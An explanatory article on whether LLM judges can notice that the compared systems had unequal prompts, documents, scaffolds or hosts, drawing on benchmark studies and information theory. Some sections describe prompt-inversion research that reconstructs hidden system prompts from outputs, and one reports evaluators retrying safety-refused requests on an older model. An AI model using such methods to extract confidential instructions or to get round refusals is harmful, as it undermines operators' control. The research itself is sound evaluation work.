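# Can an AI judge tell when the systems it compares were tested under unequal conditions?

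## How AI judges compare systems, and what makes a comparison unequal

Developers often need to know which of two AI systems does a job better. If a task has one right answer, as in arithmetic, a program can check the result. Letters, summaries and advice have no single right answer, and human graders are slow and expensive. Since 2023, many developers have instead used a large language model (LLM), the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to do the grading. The grading model is the judge, and the systems whose outputs it compares are the candidates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the method and compared the judge's choices with those of human experts. On a set of 80 two-part questions, the model GPT-4 and human experts chose the same winner in 85% of the cases where both chose one. Pairs of human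 experts agreed in 81% of such cases.

Those figures concern outputs, but most people who read a leaderboard want to know about the systems that produced them. A system that worked from the right document, followed a clearer prompt or had ten attempts may well produce better output than an equally able system without those advantages. The question is whether a judge can tell when a system had such an advantage.

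### From task to win rate

The evaluator sends the same task to both systems and saves their outputs. Software then pastes the task and the two outputs into a judge template, a reusable prompt with blanks, and sends the result to the judge. The judge writes a short assessment that ends with a verdict. The software extracts the verdict and adds it to a tally.

In their short default template, Zheng and colleagues instruct the judge to choose impartially which assistant better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The judge is to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let the order, length or names of the answers influence its decision. The template has three blanks, for the question, answer A and answer B, and the verdict is A, B or a tie. Later templates describe the criteria in more detail but keep the same blanks.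 *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) includes one with five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs side by side. In pointwise scoring, it sees one output at a time and scores it, for instance from 1 to 10. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, so 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Pointwise scoring also limits what a judge could notice about test conditions, because a judge that never sees two outputs together cannot notice that one seems to draw on better material than the other.

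The simplest tally is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a candidate wins. Evaluators with many candidates often convert wins into ratings, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a candidate that leads by D points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The benchmark Arena-Hard Auto compares each candidate with one baseline model on 500 questions, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and fits ratings to the results. Feuer and colleagues found that these ratings look much steadier than the verdicts they are based on.

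Companies now run this procedure on long pieces of office work. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Each model gets a command line and a web browser through the same software, and the ratings come from blind pairwise comparisons of the results. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 220 tasks and a panel of judges makes the comparisons.

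### What the template has no place for

A candidate's condition is everything it receives apart from the task: information, instructions, framing, tools, settings and budget. If x is the task and c_A and c_B are the two conditions, candidate A produces the output y_A = A(x, c_A), candidate B produces y_B = B(x, c_B), and the judge returns a verdict J(x, y_A, y_B). The conditions help shape the outputs, but the judge isn't given them and can only infer them from traces in the text.

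*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes this as normal practice. General-purpose judges see the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a model answer. Judges that check summaries against their sources also see the source text. Standard templates have no field for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), the policy the candidate had to follow, or the tools it used. The templates quoted above also have no field for budgets. A judge with only this information is an output-only judge. An informed judge also sees the prompts, source material, settings or logs behind the outputs.

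Some newer judges can gather evidence themselves. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists workspace files, database records and execution results among the things an ordinary judge can't see, and explains how a judge that acts as an agent can reread files and rerun steps before it decides. Such a judge might also find a candidate's instructions, but only if the evaluator has left them where the judge can access them.

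The reply format is a second obstacle. In their template, Feuer and colleagues tell the judge to use only the five listed criteria, none of which concerns how the outputs were produced. A judge could still mention a suspicion in its written assessment, but nobody will see it if the software reads only the verdict.

### Position bias, and why its remedy does not help here

One known way a comparison can treat candidates unequally is position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues produced pairs of very similar answers and showed each judge every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first.

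Newer judges still show position bias, and its direction varies. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% to 76.2% of them, depending on the model. All three models tested were small or inexpensive, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favours the second answer. Of 908 comparisons in which the order affected the verdict, the model chose whichever answer came second both times in 794, and whichever came first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position on the same material. Reasoning before the verdict helps somewhat, and raised a small Qwen judge's consistency from 83% to 91%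 in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). Pointwise scoring does not fully avoid position bias, since *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats the order in which a scoring guide lists the possible scores as another source of it.

Evaluators usually correct for position bias by having the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. If the verdicts differ, the pair counts as a tie. Evaluators with many comparisons can instead randomize the order so that the bias averages out.

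Both methods work because the advantage comes from an answer's position. They don't remove an advantage that comes from unequal test conditions, because that advantage stays with the system wherever its answer appears. If B had a useful document and A did not, B's answer is better informed in either position, and the judge will prefer it both times. The agreement between the two verdicts then makes the result look more reliable. Adding questions doesn't help either if B has the document for all of them.

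### Information, framing and resources

Conditions fall roughly into three kinds. The first is information, which includes documents, hints, worked examples and anything else that carries facts about the answer. For example, one support assistant might have the current price list while the other has to rely on what it learned in training. The effect can be very large. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, a small model's accuracy rose from 32% with no source material to 93% with all of it.

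Framing covers the candidate's role, the stakes, the tone and the instructions for doing the work. Evaluators might tell one assistant in its system prompt that a senior colleague will check every reply, and tell the other only to give helpful answers. They can also create such differences without meaning to. If they reword an ambiguous prompt until candidate A handles it well and then give B the same prompt, the wording is identical but was fitted only to A.

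Resources include tools, reasoning budget, number of attempts and the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working on a task. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the scaffold controls what the model sees, how its tool calls run, when it retries and when it stops, so every agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. The company that hosts a model can also matter. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, warns outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosts may offer the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or in a compressed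 form, and that its capabilities may differ materially as a result.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) runs several models both in its own scaffold and in their makers' coding tools, and reports that the budgets were unequal. A higher score may therefore reflect a better design or just a larger budget. The budget is a confound, meaning that it varies along with the design being studied, so nobody can credit the result to either alone.

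In practice, the kinds of inequality overlap. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session (*SkillBuffBench*, 2026). Claude Code also reloads notes it wrote in earlier sessions. One such file can contain project facts, a working style and directions for using tools. An evaluator who starts one agent in a new folder and another in a previously used one gives them different information and different framing, perhaps without noticing.

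### Fair for which claim?

Here, test conditions count as unequal only when they differ in a way that could affect the result and that is not part of what the comparison claims to measure. NAAIMES usefully separates grading from generation. Every candidate should face the same criteria and graders, whatever the purpose of the test, but how closely the prompts and settings behind the outputs should match depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

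A claim that one model is better than another given the same inputs requires everything around the models to match. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore runs all its models under identical code, with no prompt or retry rule written for any one of them. It avoids the companies' own products because a score obtained inside one reflects that product's engineering as well as the model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, likewise accept comparisons between models only where the scaffold is fixed. Identical treatment can still favor one model, because any shared scaffold, as Zhang and colleagues concede, includes design choices that interact with the models' own properties.

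The claim may instead be that one model is better when each is set up at its best. Different prompts are then legitimate, and a single shared prompt may be unfair, since a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about what the model could do. The evaluator has to put equal care into each setup, which is hard to check. If an evaluator spent a week tuning A and an afternoon tuning B, the only record may be two prompts that both look reasonable.

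But a buyer usually wants to know which product is better as sold. For that comparison, the vendor's system prompt, tools and scaffold are part of what is being tested, and only what the customer supplies has to be the same. *SkillBuffBench* tests agents this way, as models inside the scaffolds people use, but each of its comparisons changes only the model or only the scaffold.

It is often unclear what claim a published score is meant to support. According to Zhang and colleagues, readers treat the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress and a guide to which agent to deploy, and only the last reading is well defined. Because of this ambiguity, an informed judge may see that the two system prompts differ but cannot tell whether the difference is unfair until somebody tells it what the comparison is for.

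### An invented example: 100 refund questions

In an invented example, a shop tests two assistants, A and B, on the same 100 customer questions about refunds. By mistake, only B has the shop's refund policy in its system prompt. An output-only judge compares the answers, with no ties, and prefers B's on 70 questions. The shop then gives both assistants the policy and repeats the test, and the judge prefers B's answers on 48.

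B went from about 147 Elo points ahead of A to about 14 points behind. With 100 questions, the sampling error on a win rate near one half is about 5 percentage points, so B's 48% win rate shows no clear difference between the two systems. Most or all of B's lead in the first test came from the policy.

The judge may have made no mistakes in the first test. B's answers may well have been more useful to customers on 70 of the questions. The error came later, when someone took the judge's verdict on the answers to show which assistant was better. For the claim "better given the same inputs", 48 is the right figure and 70 is misleading. If the shop wants to know which assistant is better at its best, 48 is closer to the answer, though each assistant might still improve with a prompt written for it. But if B came with the policy built in and A's maker offered no way to add it, 70 would be the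 right figure for a shop choosing between the two as sold.

The shop could also have made the conditions equal by taking the policy away from B. That test might give a third score, because an assistant that is good at guessing typical refund rules may not be good at applying a written policy. Since different equal conditions can produce different scores, the evaluator still has to specify which conditions the assistants shared.

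### Detecting, identifying and correcting

To protect the shop from its mistake, a judge would need three separate abilities. The first is detection, which means noticing that the conditions differed. Detection is unprompted if the judge mentions the difference without being asked to look for one, and prompted if the judge answers correctly when asked whether the conditions were equal. The standard templates don't include that question, so only unprompted detection would help in ordinary use.

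Identification means stating what the difference was, as in "B had the refund policy and A did not." This is more useful than detection, as in "B seems to have had more to go on," because the shop can use it to fix the test.

Correcting the verdict by the right amount is much harder. The judge receives one pair of answers at a time and never the total of 70. For each pair, it would have to estimate what A would have written with the policy, then compare that with B's real answer. The repeated test shows a net shift of 22 questions, but the first set of answers doesn't show which verdicts should change. A judge told about the policy could easily undercorrect and leave B at 65, or overcorrect and push B down to 30.

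A judge can have some of the three abilities without the others. It might name the difference exactly but leave its verdict unchanged, or mark B down without giving the reason. A judge can also raise a false alarm by reporting unequal conditions when they were equal. If it suspected that every well-informed answer had been produced with help, it would catch the shop's mistake, but it would also accuse an assistant that simply knew more.

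## How much prompts, information and settings change the result

In the invented refund test, one document changed the win rate by 22 points. Real documents, prompts and settings often have larger effects, and several published measurements of these effects can be compared with the gaps between the candidates. Many of these studies scored answers with an answer key or a program. They are good evidence that conditions change outputs, but weaker evidence of how much a judge's verdict would change.

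### Source material

Kumar and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how information changes the result. They asked two models, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, 500 questions from HaluEval, a public dataset that pairs each question with supporting text. They kept the prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness) the same and changed only the material the models received. An answer counted as correct if it contained or implied the dataset's answer.

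| Material supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% | 13.0 |
| Text from another question | 20.0% | 20.4% | 0.4 |
| A plausible false answer, presented as fact | 35.8% | 32.8% | −3.0 |
| A random half of the right text | 78.0% | 81.2% | 3.2 |
| All of the right text | 92.6% | 94.8% | 2.2 |

If an evaluator accidentally gave half the text to Llama and none to Haiku, Llama would win by 33 points, even though Haiku does better when both have half the text and when both have none. A smaller mistake, giving Llama all the text and Haiku half of it, would also reverse the order, with Llama winning by 11 points.

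Even under equal conditions, the gap between the two models depends on how much text they are given. With no text, Haiku leads by 13 points. The sampling error on that difference is about 3 points with 500 questions, so the lead is real. With all the text, Haiku leads by 2.2 points with a sampling error of about 1.5, so the difference could be chance. A buyer whose assistant will always have the right document has little reason to pay for the stronger model on questions like these.

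Both models did worse with text from another question than with no text, so a search tool that fetches the wrong page may handicap a candidate. The false answer lowered Haiku's score by 12 points but did Llama no measurable harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small model knew too little for a plausible falsehood to make things worse, but they didn't test this. So anyone who learns that only one candidate had a document still has to find out whether it helped. The form of the material mattered much less here. Adding three irrelevant documents to the right text, or rewriting it as numbered facts, changed accuracy little.

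These questions are factual and come with matching supporting text, so the effect is probably near its maximum. A document is likely to matter less for writing a condolence letter than for answering a question about a date.

### Scaffolds, hosts and other settings

For agents, the scaffold can matter about as much as the model. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from twelve open-source Python projects, in which a program tests each repair. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model evaluations, reports that switching the scaffold changes results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

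Scores for older models show how a difference in scaffold can distort a comparison. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 33.2% in one called Agentless. DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% with Epoch's own tooling, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Comparing GPT-4o's Agentless score with Epoch's score for R1 would make the two models look equal, but R1 leads by 24 points when both use Agentless. Different organisations ran these tests, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. Brand and Denain do report that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's setup at all, and that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others, which would help explain why the scaffold matters so much.

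An evaluator's own scores can also stop being comparable with each other. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may read and write) in February 2026, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Because all three changed together, the rise can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. That undermines the scores as measures of programming ability, but when one model is tested in two scaffolds, its training is the same both times.

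Small changes in wording or temperature matter much less on simple tests. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice benchmark of 198 questions, and four popular software packages run it with different prompts and with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of a single setup varied over the same range, so the six-point spread should not be attributed to configuration. With so few questions, a score near 77% has a sampling error of about 3 points.

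How a request reaches the model can matter more than how it is worded. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. Epoch ran several open models through different hosting companies and found that every model's results varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch counted errors as failures in this test, which it doesn't normally do for published scores.

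One fault that Epoch found would be particularly hard to detect from the records. Evaluators can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort. When requests went to Amazon's hosting service through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An informed judge that saw "high" in the evaluator's settings would have had no reason to doubt it.

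Sometimes even the model that answers changes. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 in the coding tool Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. Through the programming interface, the same flag produced a refusal. Some evaluators counted the refusal as a failure and others retried the request on Opus 4.8, so scores published under the name Fable 5 don't all measure the same thing.

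### Instructions and framing

Instructions can shift a result even if they don't mention what the evaluator is measuring. For the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions to the models behind several chatbots. The system prompt limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and the main measure was how often a model gave only the left-leaning argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test with parts of that prompt removed.

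With the full prompt, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument in about 80% of its answers. That share fell to 62.0% without the word limit and to 34.0% without any system prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8, the corresponding shares were 38.0%, 16.7% and 9.3%. Claude's answers were less one-sided in all three conditions, by roughly 25 to 45 points. But GPT-5.5 with no system prompt (34.0%) looks slightly more balanced than Claude with the full prompt (38.0%).

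The word limit had the clearest effect, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. The sentence "Do not give the essay a title" also seemed to matter more than the reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one position, but that difference was within the margin of error. The post disputes the newspaper's conclusions and relies on language models to label the answers. However, a manual check of 30 labels found no errors, and mislabelling is very unlikely to explain drops as large as 29 and 46 points.

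People seem to connect one-sidedness with lower quality, though the two are different. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by Andrew Hall and coauthors in which prompting a model to take a neutral stance led users to rate its answers as less biased and of higher quality. A system told to be neutral could therefore beat an equally capable one without that instruction in a comparison of political answers.

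Instructions aimed directly at the behaviour under test can have a larger effect. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, gives results for 49 malicious requests to Claude Code, each run ten times. Opus 4.5 refused 77.80% of them and the older Opus 4.1 refused 48.16%. Anthropic then added instructions to the system prompt and a reminder to consider whether a file was malicious each time the model opened one. Refusals rose to 97.35% for Opus 4.5 and 84.29% for Opus 4.1, so the older model with these additions refused more often than the newer one without them.

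The same effect is much smaller where models already do well. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports how often its models responded harmlessly to risky requests about disordered eating. Without a system prompt, the models' rates ranged from 97.07% to 97.99%, a gap of less than one percentage point. Adding the Claude.ai system prompt raised the rates of the three models tested both ways by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

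### A published comparison: political even-handedness

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic compared its models with four competitors on political even-handedness and described each model's setup. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, in nine types of task such as persuasive essays, analysis and jokes. The prompts in a pair ask for the same thing from opposite sides. For example, one asks why some people believe Republican healthcare policies are superior, and the other asks the same about Democratic policies.

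The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads two responses from the same candidate under the same condition and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the repository that holds the test materials, a pair counts as even-handed if the judge gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. The judge also scores each response for how much it acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request. Unlike in an ordinary pairwise comparison, the judge never sees Claude's answer beside GPT-5's. The candidates are compared only in the final table of scores, after the judge has finished.

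| Candidate | System prompt | Reasoning | Even-handed pairs | Opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Lowest setting | 97% | 19% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | On | 96% | 34% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude.ai's | Off | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude.ai's | Off | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | None | Low | 89% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | Not stated | 66% | 31% | 9% |

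Claude was tested with the latest system prompt from Claude.ai, which Anthropic had recently updated with instructions to be even-handed, including to represent multiple perspectives where people disagree and to prefer neutral terms. Claude therefore had written guidance on the behaviour being scored, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

Anthropic says it made the setups as comparable as possible and included system prompts where they were publicly available, but could not hold everything constant because the models and the products around them differ. It ran Claude without extended thinking because that was the default. Anthropic warns that differences in configuration might affect the results and that system prompts can appreciably change even-handedness. It invites others to repeat the test with different settings and has published the prompts and grading instructions they would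 need.

Those are reasonable grounds for a comparison of products, and Claude.ai users get the system prompt. But ChatGPT users get GPT-5 with whatever instructions OpenAI adds, and the test left those out. The table therefore compares Claude as sold with GPT-5 and Gemini as bare models, so it fits neither "better given the same inputs" nor "better as sold". Epoch AI avoids this problem in its own benchmark runs by giving every model an empty system prompt, although few customers use that setup.

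It is hard to tell how much the prompts mattered because Anthropic's post gives no score for Claude without its prompt, or for GPT-5 with a similar one. The main measure shows no obvious pattern, since Gemini came first without a system prompt and Llama came last with one. The five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is too large to be chance on 1,350 pairs if the pairs are independent, but it could come from the models, the prompts, the reasoning settings or some mixture.

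On opposing views, the four candidates with system prompts scored between 31% and 46%, and the two without scored 17% and 19%. Six candidates are too few to prove that the prompts caused the gap, and the companies also train their models differently. But Anthropic credits its prompt with some of the effect. It reports in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published the same month, that the new model beat GPT-5 and Gemini on this measure, and it takes the model's strong results as a sign that the even-handedness prompt continues to steer the model as intended.

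Reasoning settings can also change the result, and their effect can differ between generations of models. In 2025, Anthropic ran its own models with extended thinking on and off and found no significant improvement in even-handedness. In 2026, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that all three models tested on the same 1,350 pairs were more even-handed with extended thinking on.

Anthropic has since been stricter when comparing its own models. It left Claude Mythos Preview out of the 2026 results because, it says, that model has no default system prompt. The same rule would have excluded GPT-5 and Gemini in 2025. Even a consistent setup leaves some variation, though. Sonnet 4.5 scored 35% for opposing views in the 2025 post but 26.2% in the later system card for Claude Opus 4.6, both times with its public system prompt and without extended thinking.

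### Why agreement between graders cannot reveal the difference

Because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was grading Claude models, Anthropic checked whether other graders would reach the same verdicts. It had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 grade each candidate's responses to 250 prompts, using the same instructions. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 in 92% of cases and with Opus 4.1 in 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85% of cases.

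Comparing Claude's grades with GPT-5's is a sensible check for favouritism, and it showed that the two graders applied the same instructions differently. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response politely avoided the request, or in which one side got noticeably better arguments, whereas Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

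Agreement between the two graders could not show that the candidates had different system prompts, and adding more graders would not have helped. Both graders read the same prompts and responses, but neither saw how the candidates were set up. Any effect of a system prompt was already in the responses they read. If Claude's system prompt had raised its score from 89% to 94%, both graders would have correctly marked its responses as more balanced. Without that system prompt, they would have agreed just as well on the lower score.

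The 92% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs in the test were even-handed. Two graders who usually answered "similarly helpful" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which it calls moderate. If that kappa refers to the same verdicts as the 92%, the two graders would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance.

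An AI judge can label answers accurately without detecting how the test conditions affected them. In a repeat of the Washington Post's test, GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of 180 of the newspaper's labels, according to *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*. Those labels accurately described answers written under a 30-word limit, but removing the system prompt cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers by more than half.

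## What an output can reveal about the conditions behind it

A judge that sees only outputs can detect a candidate's condition only through the traces that condition leaves in them. This limits how well any judge can detect the condition, however capable it is, and in simple cases the limit is easy to calculate.

### The limit on any output-only judge

Under the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. So if a judge learns about the condition a candidate was tested under only through the candidate's output, its assessment can't contain more information about that condition than the output does. A stronger judge, a longer chain of reasoning or a panel of judges may use more of the information in the output, but can't add to it. The limit doesn't apply to a judge that can also open logs or prompt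 files, because these are another source of evidence.

General knowledge about AI systems helps a judge interpret what it reads. The limit already allows for this, because it applies even to a judge that knows exactly how often each condition produces each possible output.

Suppose that a candidate worked under one of two equally likely conditions, and the judge must guess which one from a single output. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the probabilities of output y under the two conditions. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all possible outputs. It is 0 if the two conditions produce every output equally often, and 1 if no output can occur under both. The judge's best strategy is to guess whichever condition makes the output more likely, which gives:

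best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

When the total variation distance (TV) is 0, the judge can do no better than chance. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*. The prompts "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the answer 2, so the answer can't show which prompt the model received.

The same inequality also shows that a change in conditions cannot move the win rate by more than the TV between the outputs, because the verdict depends on the outputs. In the invented refund test, giving A the policy cut B's win rate from 70% to 48%. If those rates are exact, A's answers with and without the policy have a TV of at least 0.22. Someone who knew both distributions could then identify A's condition from one answer at least 61% of the time. Any advantage that changes many verdicts must therefore also change the outputs, although the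 judge may not know how to recognize the change.

### An invented example: the clause about opened software

Suppose the shop's refund policy has an unusual clause about opened software. An assistant cites the clause in 40% of its answers when it has the policy. Without the policy, it cites such a clause in 2% of answers, perhaps because it has seen similar rules elsewhere. The judge knows both rates and initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to have had the policy or not.

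| What the judge sees | Chance with the policy | Chance without it | Probability that the assistant had the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer that cites the clause | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| One answer that doesn't cite it | 60% | 98% | 38% |
| Ten answers that don't cite it | 0.6% | 82% | 0.7% |

One answer that doesn't cite the clause is weak evidence that the assistant lacked the policy, because most answers written with the policy don't cite the clause either. Ten such answers are strong evidence if they are independent and each question gave the assistant the same opportunity to cite the clause. Ten answers to questions about delivery times would be no evidence, because those questions give it no reason to cite the clause.

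The total variation distance (TV) for this cue is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, so a judge that relies on the clause alone can be right at most 69% of the time from one answer. Other traces in the answer, such as exact deadlines, could raise that limit. With ten answers, the limit for the clause alone rises to about 97%, and the best rule is to infer the policy if at least two answers cite the clause. An ordinary pairwise judge can't use this rule because it sees only one pair at a time.

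Deciding whether two candidates had equal conditions is even harder. Suppose that A and B run on the same model, that each had an even chance of receiving the policy, and that the judge sees one answer from each. The judge's best rule for this cue is to report unequal conditions when exactly one answer cites the clause. That rule is right only 57% of the time, because the judge is uncertain about both candidates and the TV falls to 0.38², or about 0.14. If the judge already knows that A lacked the policy, the limit returns to 69%.

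An occasional advantage is even harder to notice. If B finds the policy through a search tool that works for only one question in five, it will cite the clause in 9.6% of its answers. The total variation distance (TV) then falls to 0.076, and a judge who sees one answer can guess B's condition correctly at most 54% of the time.

### Did the model or the condition cause the difference?

These calculations assume that the judge has accurate figures for how often the assistant cites the clause with and without the policy. In a real comparison, the candidates are usually different models that behave differently. If B cites a clause like this in 40% of its answers even without the policy, seeing the clause leaves the probability that B had the policy at 50%.

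More answers don't solve this problem. Thousands of them could establish that B cites the clause in 40% of its answers and A in 2%, but not whether B had the policy or simply writes that way.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that in earlier work, classifiers trained on outputs could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. They then trained similar classifiers to tell four models from compressed versions of themselves, using 10,000 examples of each version, and accuracy stayed within two points of chance (50%). A judge that looks for differences in style will therefore mostly find differences between the models, which the comparison is supposed to measure, and may miss a difference in their setup.

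A change in settings can also look like a change of model. If a hosted model scores below its published results, the company may have substituted a weaker model or used a higher temperature. Cai and colleagues point out that an outsider can't tell which if the company doesn't disclose the temperature. A system prompt can also disguise a model. When the researchers used system prompts to tell three other models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually identified themselves as LLaMA.

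Someone trying to separate the two explanations needs reference outputs, which are outputs from the same candidate on the same questions under known conditions. In the refund test, the shop could run B with and without the policy. If B cites the clause in 40% of answers with the policy and 2% without it, the citations are good evidence that B had the policy. They are no evidence of that if the rate is 40% both times. But a shop that can run B both ways can also repeat the comparison under equal conditions, which would answer its question directly. Reference outputs are more useful to an outsider who has the published answers and access to the models but did not run the original test.

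### Reconstructing the prompt

Several research groups have built programs that reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. The groups mainly study whether companies can keep prompts secret, but their results also roughly measure how much information about a condition the output contains.

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a program called output2prompt on 30,000 prompts and gave it 64 outputs for each prompt it had to reconstruct. On short instructions to the chat version of Llama-2, it recovered the exact wording 21.1% of the time. For system prompts, the researchers used GPT-4o to assess whether the original and the reconstruction were likely to produce similar outputs. The result was yes for 99% of synthetic prompts that resembled the training data, and for 22 of 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store.

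Those system prompt results are probably much better than a judge could expect in an ordinary evaluation. The 64 outputs were mostly the assistant's descriptions of itself and its uses, which reveal far more about its instructions than answers about refunds would.

Later methods need fewer outputs, but they still recover a system prompt's meaning far more often than its wording. With eight outputs per prompt, Ye and colleagues' method produced a reconstruction that GPT-4o rated as similar to the original in 94.2% of cases and that matched the exact wording in 0.4%. The method also needs access to the model's parameters.

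An evaluator can often detect unequal conditions from the general meaning of a prompt. If it learns that system B had a refund policy, it doesn't need the exact wording. But a reconstructed prompt may omit a line that matters a great deal, such as the 30-word limit in the Washington Post's test of political answers, even if it is right about everything else.

Judging conditions from a single output can also produce false alarms. Li and Klabjan (2025), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, asked GPT-3.5 to infer a prompt from one answer about start-up ideas. Its reconstruction included customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were in the answer but not the prompt. Given five answers to the same prompt, GPT-3.5 no longer added customer service or data analytics. A judge that reads one answer from each candidate could similarly report a hint that the candidate never received. Several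 answers to the same question would help the judge separate what the prompt asked for from what the model happened to write, but many evaluations collect only one.

Some instructions leave no trace in a model's outputs because nothing activates them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a system prompt that makes a model act as a historical analyst until the user types a certain keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. If nobody types the keyword, the outputs contain no sign of the second role. An evaluator needn't worry about missing such an instruction in a finished test, because the instruction cannot have affected the answers. Missing it would matter only if someone assumed the result also applied to users who type the keyword.

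### Comparing sets of outputs

An evaluator can test whether two setups differ, without reconstructing either one, by collecting many outputs from each and checking whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

In *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues present Prompt Detective, a method that compares two groups of outputs to determine whether a model used a particular system prompt. They found that even minor changes to a prompt produce measurably different responses. The tester must already have a specific prompt in mind, so the method is better for checking a suspected prompt than for discovering an unknown one. A test like this could also find a difference between outputs from two different models given identical prompts.

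*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether a company that hosts a model is serving the version its developer released. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, then compares outputs in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test finds a difference if outputs from different models match less often than outputs from the same model, by more than chance would explain.

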